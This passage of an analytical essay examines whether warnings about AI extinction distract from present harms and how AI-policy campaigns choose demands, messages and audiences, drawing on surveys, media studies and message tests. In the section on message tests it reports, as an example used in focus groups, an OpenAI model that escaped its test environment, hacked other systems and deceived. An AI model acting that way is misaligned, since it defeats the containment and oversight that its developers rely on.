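Hoes and Gilardi also report that people were more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, but they did not ask participants how worried they were. In answer to the three questions they did ask, participants rated immediate harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. The difference in likelihood is unsurprising, since immediate harms such as biased decisions already happen.

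### What one set of headlines can't show

Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so they could measure how reading them affected people's opinions immediately afterwards, but not the effect of months of news about extinction. Over that time, people might grow used to the warnings, or might gradually stop reading about anything else. As COVID-19 cases rose, people paid less attention to climate change, though they didn't worry about it less. An experiment that shows everyone five headlines can't detect that kind of loss of attention.

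The comparison with a group that read nothing also leaves out competition for news space. If an editor has room for one AI story and chooses extinction over facial recognition, the extinction story may not make readers any less concerned about facial recognition, but they miss what they would have learned from the other story.

Separate ratings can also miss a change in priorities. If someone's rating for biased AI stays at 7 while their rating for extinction rises from 5 to 8, they may now want the government to deal with extinction first. The first two studies included a ranking task, but Hoes and Gilardi's main test of distraction uses the ratings.

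Ratings and forced choices can give different results, even among specialists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of AI risks within their own expertise, then chose the three domains that concerned them most from the full list of 24. The domain covering overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns. Part of the difference may arise because experts could choose risks they hadn't rated. Still, stable ratings would not be enough to conclude that nobody's priorities had changed.

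In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effects on institutions, funding and regulation an open question.

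### Whether extinction stories replaced other stories

News coverage of AI grew after ChatGPT's release, so a topic's share of that coverage could fall even as the number of articles about it rose. If coverage grew fivefold, for example, and bias had made up 30 percent of it, bias would get fewer articles only if its share fell below 6 percent. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* concludes that total coverage grew so much that almost any topic related to AI took up more space after November 2022 than before.

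Extinction also makes up a small part of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6 percent) covered risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal and rights issues, including privacy and discrimination. Only 7.24 percent covered existential risks. Even if each of those had replaced an article about a present harm, the loss would have been about one article in 14.

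That calculation needs some caution. Allaham and colleagues reported an average over nearly three years, so the share could have been much higher in the spring of 2023. They used a language model to sort the articles and could collect only free ones. One extinction story on a front page may also matter more than ten short reports about privacy.

*Setting the AI Agenda* covers 74 Swedish opinion articles, of which 31 were mainly about short-term risks and 11 about long-term ones. One mathematician wrote four of those 11, and none were by politicians or representatives of nonprofit groups. In Sweden, at least, a few people warned persistently about extinction, but the subject hadn't taken over the debate.

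More recent figures show reports of some present harms falling and others rising. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, published in TIME, Booth (2026) wrote that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Over the same period, reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots rose, and reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. The declines are what a critic would expect if warnings about extinction were crowding out present harms, but the harms that rose are present harms too. If anything pushed discrimination out of the news, deepfake scams are a more likely cause than warnings about extinction.

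The timing also suggests that warnings about extinction did not draw attention away from discrimination. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, unfair discrimination has made up a shrinking share of the reported incidents in its category since 2020, three years before the dispute, while exposure to toxic content has made up a growing share. A fall in reports could also mean that there were fewer incidents, or that journalists no longer found them new.

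OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports of AI harms into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share while others lose it. According to the organisation's online monitor, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news (OECD). Much of the rest is presumably about products, investment and politics. A campaigner against biased AI may therefore be losing more media coverage to product launches than to warnings of extinction.

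The share of articles on a topic can also hide differences in what outlets mean by it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9 percent from left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones reported on people of color whom algorithms had refused mortgages or misidentified as criminals. The right-leaning outlets also put more emphasis on mass harm and extinction when writing about failures of AI systems. More coverage of extinction in those outlets would therefore not have displaced the stories that most critics had in mind, because they weren't running many of those stories.

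*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) likewise found that three leading American dailies emphasise everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures. None of these studies isolates the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, when warnings of extinction reached their largest audience. Researchers could run a much stronger test by counting stories about bias and job loss just before and after the resignation.

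### Laws, grants and a crowded summit

An analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023 examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, funding and the history of environmentalism for signs that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. Its author works in AI governance and feels closer to the people who worry about extinction, but called each piece of evidence weak on its own.

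Present harms stayed on the policy agenda in 2023 despite the warnings about extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of talk about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. But this evidence doesn't show how much more lawmakers would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

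The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the critics' case better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to the wider harms. They may be right, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions, which makes it more like Hilgartner and Bosk's arenas than the public's mind is. The House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

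The forum analysis applied a simple causal model to the search data. In the model, interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias depended on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and unknown influences assumed to be independent of one another. The analysis found no clear effect on ten of the 14 topics. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the critic Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and those for AI ethics by 0.1 (95 percent interval −0.24 to −0.02).

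The independence assumption is doubtful because a single event can make people search for several of these topics at once. Copyright is far too broad a search term to reveal much about interest in AI. The small negative result for AI ethics is closer to what critics predicted, although searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation after existential risk became prominent. Attention to extinction may have slowed that growth slightly, or the model may have left something out.

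Several critics, including Whittaker and Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage. But follower counts measure attention to a person, and only indirectly to a cause. These critics were prominent in the argument over extinction, so their new followers may have been interested in that argument rather than in bias or labour rights.

The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on current harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the 2023 awards may reflect priorities from before the dispute. A few grants also aren't enough to show how total funding for this work changed.

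Critics have good reason to examine who funds work on existential risk from AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* credits three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, with the growth of hundreds of organisations devoted to that risk. Such spending can give one view much more influence over governments. It takes money from work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work, or if other donors followed their lead. Neither the forum analysis nor Freethink's account establishes whether either is true.

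The comparison with environmentalism is the weakest of the five. People who campaign against overfishing rarely complain that climate change distracts from it, but the forum analysis suggests that this is because most environmentalists care about both. Many more people in the AI debate take only one kind of risk seriously. The analysis's author thought the dispute about distraction mattered less than the underlying dispute about how large each risk is. If the risk of extinction were negligible, time spent on it would be wasted whether or not it took time away from work on bias.

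Some critics have changed their minds. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think that warnings about extinction would distract from present harms. He thought they had distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy. He also thought the camps focused on extinction and on present harms had often benefited from each other since the 2023 executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. Others still disagree. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

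### Whether the two concerns strengthen each other

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and fears extinction from it, argues that worrying about one danger of AI usually makes people worry more about the others. He reasons that someone who hears about a new danger is unlikely to decide that the others are less frightening. He therefore thinks people should assume that claims that one worry distracts from another are false unless there is specific evidence for them.

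Similarly, in Johnson and Tversky's experiments, a story about one cause of death raised estimates for many others. Mowshowitz read Hoes and Gilardi's results as showing that news about existential risk clearly increases concern about immediate risks, but the results only partly support him. Concern clearly increased in Study 1, but the increases in Study 3 were smaller and could be due to chance, and impact ratings fell in Study 2. The data are good evidence against a large loss of concern, but only weak evidence of a gain.

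Mowshowitz allows for exceptions, such as money for reducing risks, which is limited and has to be divided. He also thinks listing many dangers can backfire, because opponents attack the least plausible one and ignore the rest. Campaigners therefore have a reason to leave out weak arguments, even if listeners' concern is unlimited.

He also thinks the damage has run mostly in the other direction. By his account, Republicans in Washington came to associate the word "safety" with left-wing ideas about AI ethics, which made them reluctant to listen to warnings about extinction. He offers no figures for this. If he is right, the advocates were limited by their credibility with Republicans rather than by the public's concern. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't rule this out, because they mainly tested whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms, and the reverse effect could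 be different.

Some remedies can also help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. A law that lets independent inspectors examine AI models could help them find both discriminatory behaviour and dangerous capabilities, though inspectors with little time would still have to decide what to look for first. Halting the development of more powerful systems would postpone some future job losses as well as the danger of extinction. But a rule against biased hiring software would do little to prevent extinction, and a halt would do nothing about biased software that employers already use. People can therefore sincerely want both problems solved and still disagree about which law to pass first.

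## How much an AI campaign can ask of the public

A campaign for new laws has to turn people's concern into demands. It must decide how many to make, how large they should be, what to say first and whom to approach. These decisions are subject to different limits, and many campaigners who want few demands have reasons unrelated to how much the public can care about.

### How many demands

PauseAI, an international campaign group, demands only a pause in the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. Da Rui and Fournes argue for limiting the campaign to this demand in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds co-written by the group's chief executive. They regard the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would support a better means if one appeared. But they think a movement can't unite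 behind a carefully hedged list of policies and needs "one clear, defensible demand".

Da Rui and Fournes's argument is mainly about politicians. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes believe that politicians judge letters by how many arrive, how committed the writers seem and whether they ask for the same thing. On that view, a thousand people have more influence if they make one demand than if they make ten, however many causes each of them could support.

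Supporters of a broad coalition would rather start with what already bothers people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people. It contrasts the marchers with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, and a company is building a data center behind the local school. One child spends hours on ChatGPT, and another wants to leave college for a construction job. They could all join a campaign without first believing that AI might cause human extinction. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, calls such worries the "symptoms". In his view, the disease is unaccountable investors and executives, whom people worried about extinction also want to restrain.

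A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose each demand attracts a voter with probability *a*, puts her off with probability *v*, and otherwise leaves her indifferent. She joins if at least one demand attracts her and none puts her off. If her reactions to *n* demands are independent, the probability that she joins is

*P*(*n*) = (1 − *v*)ⁿ − (1 − *a* − *v*)ⁿ.

If *a* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.1, the probability is 40 percent with one demand, 56 percent with two, 60 percent with three and 59 percent with four. If *v* is 0.3, the probability stays at 40 percent with a second demand and falls to 32 percent with a third. In this model, a campaign can lose a voter by asking for too many things even though her concern is unlimited.

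The best evidence on how people react to combined demands is about climate policy. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes had 2,476 Americans choose three times between two randomly assembled climate packages (*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, 2020). Including affordable housing made people 11 percentage points more likely to choose a package, compared with 9 points for a $15 minimum wage, 8 for free college tuition and 7 for government health insurance. Economic measures added between 6 points (retraining fossil fuel workers) and 12 (a job guarantee). Health insurance and free tuition made Republicans less likely to choose a package, while housing and the minimum wage made no clear difference to them.

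Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, found no such gains. In their study, 2,521 American adults rated four climate policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), either alone or each combined with one other measure. Adding better roads, bridges and railways changed average support by −0.01, and adding economic redistribution changed it by 0.00. Social justice measures lowered it by 0.05, and a pause in new environmental regulations lowered it by 0.08. The social justice measures reduced support among conservatives without significantly raising it among liberals, and the regulatory pause reduced support among liberals without raising it among conservatives.

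The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Bergquist and colleagues made people choose one package from each pair, so exactly half of all packages won, whatever they contained. A voter who would reject both in a referendum still had to pick one, and if she picked the one with a job guarantee, the guarantee appeared to raise support. Marshall and colleagues measured support directly, which is closer to what a campaign needs to know. They estimated that redistribution had no effect, but with a standard error of 0.02, the true effect could be a gain or loss of about 0.04. The studies are good evidence that including a measure one side dislikes can reduce support for the whole package, but only weak evidence that including a popular measure increases it.

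That lesson probably applies to AI, but the percentages don't. Free tuition has little to do with carbon emissions, whereas jobs, data centers and safety tests all concern AI, so voters may be less likely to see an AI package as a list of one party's favourite causes. The parties are also less divided over AI than over climate change. But most Americans already knew which party favoured climate policy. Because AI is a newer issue, they might infer from an unpopular addition which party's cause it is.

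Limited attention could also restrict how many demands a campaign can make, because someone who hears a list on the doorstep may remember only one item. Neither experiment tested this, since participants had the package in front of them when they answered.

### Allies who want something else

Some people in AI safety accept that a coalition would be larger but fear losing control of it. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, predicted that such an alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem (Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). One of his examples was data centers' water use, on which AI safety researchers and local protesters often disagree.

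In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht used this fear to argue against any popular movement. He wrote that arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to bring crowds onto the streets, so organisers would have to recruit people through job losses, the environment and dislike of technology companies. These recruits would become attached to particular demands, while the policies that experts consider useful keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would already have been out of date. Road safety campaigners can justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to falling deaths, but leaders of an AI movement would struggle to justify a change of course because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. More popular neighbouring causes would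 then take over the movement.

He also thinks a movement would damage support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because the opposition looked spontaneous. If safety groups had organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. A movement's worst moments would also harm the reputation of expert groups that had nothing to do with them.

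Leicht opposes a mass movement, but he does not claim that the public has no concern to spare. He considers public support and credibility with experts to be AI safety's two main assets. The limits he sees are trust and the leaders' control over what supporters ask for.

PauseAI's answer is to control its organisation tightly. National groups must follow a common charter, and the central team can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. People can therefore join for many reasons without adding to its demands. A demand to stop at whatever level AI has reached also partly answers Leicht's point about outdated policies, because it contains no threshold that can go out of date. But it leaves open when development could start again.

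McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will decide what the laws contain. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, pointed to climate campaigners, who use very different tactics but share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. She wondered whether groups concerned with AI could ever agree on a common goal. Screenwriters on strike and researchers writing about superintelligence don't obviously have one. All sides rely on selected examples, so the evidence that coalitions drift is no stronger than the evidence that they hold together.

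### Making room by reducing other alarms

People on social media see so many warnings that they can't tell which to take seriously. Some people who fear extinction from AI have therefore suggested reducing the number of false alarms about other things, as well as spreading their own warning.

Suppose someone sees *x* warnings about AI catastrophe and *y* warnings about other things in a week. AI's share of the warnings is *x*/(*x* + *y*). Adding one AI warning raises that share by about *y*/(*x* + *y*)², and removing one of the others raises it by about *x*/(*x* + *y*)². If the person sees one AI warning and 99 others, a second AI warning raises AI's share from 1 percent to 1.98 percent, while removing one of the others raises it only to 1.01 percent. A campaign would have to remove about 50 of the other warnings to raise AI's share as much as it could by adding one of its own.

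The proposal makes more sense if false alarms reduce trust in all alarms. But a campaign would have to declare publicly which other warnings are false, which means taking sides on subjects far from AI. The campaign might also silence an alarm that would have helped. On Bluesky, attention to Israel-Palestine rose along with attention to the war in Iran.

### How large a demand

A demand can be large because it would change a lot or because it requires a lot of its supporters. An international halt to advanced AI would be a huge change, but a supporter can ask for it in an email that takes a minute to send. Stopping one data center would change much less but may take months of evening meetings. The claim that public concern is limited is about how much supporters will give up, so it is a reason for a campaign to ask less of them, but not a reason to seek a smaller policy change.

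People resist a policy when they expect to pay for it. The largest effects in Bergquist and colleagues' experiments came from household energy bills. Compared with a $10 monthly increase, a $35 increase made people 12 points less likely to choose a policy package, and a $55 increase made them 21 points less likely. If the effects simply add up, a job guarantee and affordable housing together (23 points) would barely offset the $55 increase. Raising government spending from $100 billion to $500 billion a year made people 9 points less likely to choose a package.

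Nobody has measured what voters think they would lose from a pause in AI. The research firm Engagious held focus groups, described in its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), in which participants disbelieved many of the benefits that a pro-AI script promised for health, food production and the economy. They may therefore feel they would lose little from a pause. Some conservative men did think national security would suffer, because American rules wouldn't bind China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so they may find a treaty easier to accept than a smaller, purely American law.

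Whether a demand is specific also seems to matter more than whether it is modest. Conservatives in the same groups reacted better to particular measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted the bureaucracy that would enforce it. Leicht considers transparency rules and whistleblower protections too minor to inspire a movement. Asking for an easy measure first could weaken support for a harder one, as it did in the carbon-tax experiments.

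A small demand can also lead to a larger change. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* describes Meta's 2021 proposal for a data center outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. Campaigners lost the council vote that December. Within months, the national government had suspended new projects of that size, local elections had given opponents a majority, and the Senate had blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta withdrew in July 2022, and the Netherlands later confined the largest data centers to two sites. In Ireland, by contrast, the grid operator paused new connections around Dublin in 2021 for fear of blackouts. Nobody had voted for the pause, so campaigners had no political victory to defend when it lapsed in December 2025.

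People who campaign on the issue chose these two cases. Blocking a data center in one country also does little to limit what AI can do if the company builds it in another. There is strong evidence that voters dislike household costs, but hardly any that they reject a policy merely because it is ambitious.

### What to say first

Most campaigners who have tested their messages advise against opening with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

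In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, where Trippenbach and colleagues work, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

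This format, like the most-important-problem question, makes the messages compete. If a message appeared *N* times, and people picked it as best *B* times and worst *W* times, its simplest score is

(*B* − *W*)/*N*.

Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores balance around zero and some must be negative. Even if all 18 messages had made people want to march on Washington, existential risk could still have come last with a negative score. The test therefore shows which theme people preferred, but not whether a message about extinction moves anyone to act.

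Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. One bad message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in a similar way.

The results don't fit the first psychological reason very well. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but they ranked third, ahead of inequality and mental health. The third reason fits better. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy despite its subject. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

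Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. They had already concluded that the public must demand AI regulation and wanted to know how to persuade people to do so. That doesn't make their data wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable, especially since the test took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon resigned.

Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments on 3,467 people and also found that the extinction argument moved the fewest people to act (ZNetwork). But AI's environmental effects ranked first, and jobs ranked much lower. Trippenbach and colleagues included no environmental message, so the two studies don't contradict each other on this point. In the trial, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, rather than fear or anxiety. The article reporting these results also urges funders to support campaigns against data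 centers, so this finding needs replicating too.

In July and August 2026, Engagious tested scripts about AI with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The recommended script starts with present problems such as jobs, children and privacy. It then describes an emerging danger, moves on to possible catastrophes and ends with six measures, including government safety tests, an emergency off switch and more local control over data centers.

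In the first round, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the warning became much more persuasive.

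This is useful evidence for including a real example, but weaker evidence about the order. No group heard about catastrophe first and jobs second, and Engagious already expected the recommended order to work before it began. The second script also differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction.

In the first round, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for safety tests might not need to convince people of the extinction risk, though a campaign for a worldwide halt probably would. Some people who work on AI risk object to opening with present harms because they think only drastic measures would help, and that nobody will accept those without understanding how powerful the systems could become.

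If public concern is limited, the limit is on what people are willing to think about. The pandemic surveys give little reason to believe that talking about jobs first would make people less able to worry about extinction later.

### Whom to ask

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the people most likely to respond. They used a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and a statistical model to sort respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and society. Five groups stood out for combining a habit of civic action with either concern about AI or jobs exposed to it. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", includes an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries. They use AI eagerly, worry about its risks and protest much more than their neighbours do.

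If public concern is limited, people who already protest should have the least left to give, so they are an odd choice of target. Trippenbach and colleagues chose them because they take action, and didn't test whether they would drop another cause for AI. Data center campaigns offer some evidence that new people can be reached too. Deeda Seed of the Center for Biological Diversity says these campaigns stir people "who have never taken a public stand on any issue before" (ZNetwork). Seed is a campaigner describing her own side, but newcomers like these would count against the premise that undecided people have no concern to spare.

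Da Rui and Fournes think that who does the asking matters more than what type of person is asked. They cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, rather than in how strongly they believed. PauseAI therefore trains volunteers to recruit people they know. It reserves this approach for demanding commitments, since an action that takes a minute can spread among strangers.

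A movement that wants a broader base could keep missing many of the people most worried about AI if it recruits through its members' friends. The marchers in San Francisco were mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer, and their friends may be much like them. Transformer also cites a Seismic survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

Leicht would give each group its own organisation. His model is Encode, which represents young people and has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Other groups could speak for workers or for artists whose work AI companies have copied. This suits the small issue publics that Krosnick described, because each person hears only about the part of AI they already care about. But these groups might not ask for anything that reduces the risk of extinction, so Leicht's plan leaves that task largely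 to experts.

### One voter, two campaigns

Ruth, the invented citizen who ranks prices first, has no settled view on AI. Suppose a campaigner asks her to support a pause in frontier AI (the most capable systems). Now suppose the campaigner instead offers a package: help for workers replaced by AI, a rule requiring data centers to pay the full cost of their electricity, and government safety tests for powerful models.

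| What Ruth has to do | Pause in frontier AI | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Pay attention | Listen to a danger unconnected with her bills | Listen to a proposal about her electricity bill |
| Believe | More capable AI could be catastrophic | AI is affecting bills or jobs |
| Accept the remedy | A pause is possible and other countries would join | No part of the package is objectionable |
| Act | Ask her representative for a pause | Ask for all three measures |

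The demand for a pause is most likely to fail in the second and third rows. Ruth may think the danger is science fiction, in which case hearing about the escaped OpenAI model would probably persuade her more than a warning from Sam Altman. Or she may believe in the danger but assume that nobody can stop AI. Da Rui and Fournes think this fatalism is self-fulfilling, because people who expect a campaign to fail don't join it. Ruth hasn't run out of concern in either case, so asking her to do less in support of the same pause, such as giving a signature instead of sending an email, would not help.

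The package gets her attention more easily, but she could reject it because of one part, such as help for displaced workers, which she might see as a new welfare programme. People can also worry about jobs without seeing them as a political issue. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Ruth may also support the package but mention only her electricity bill when she writes. Suppose the demand for a pause produces 60 letters and the package produces 100, of which only 30 mention safety tests. The package then draws more letters, but only half as many ask for action on powerful models. In general, if a package brings in *m* times as many letters, more than 1/*m* of them must mention the safety measure for the package to produce more letters about powerful models. Here *m* is 100/60, so more than 60 percent would have to mention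 the tests. A representative who reads mostly about electricity bills could pass the electricity rule, drop the tests and reasonably believe she had done what voters wanted.

An experiment could replace these invented numbers. Researchers would give randomly chosen voters one of the two scripts, invite them to write to their representatives, and count what the voters asked for. Recruiting participants for message experiments is fairly cheap. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 for about 1,600 people in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

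Ruth can write either letter while still ranking prices first, but that ranking limits what a campaign can get from her when she votes. If one candidate has a better plan for prices and the other wants to pause AI, she will probably choose the first, however worried she is about AI. A campaign for a pause can win her vote only if she thinks the candidates are about equally good on prices, or if it persuades both of them to support the pause. The package is more likely to affect her choice because the electricity rule is about the cost of living. But she could then vote for any candidate who promises lower bills, including one who opposes safety tests.
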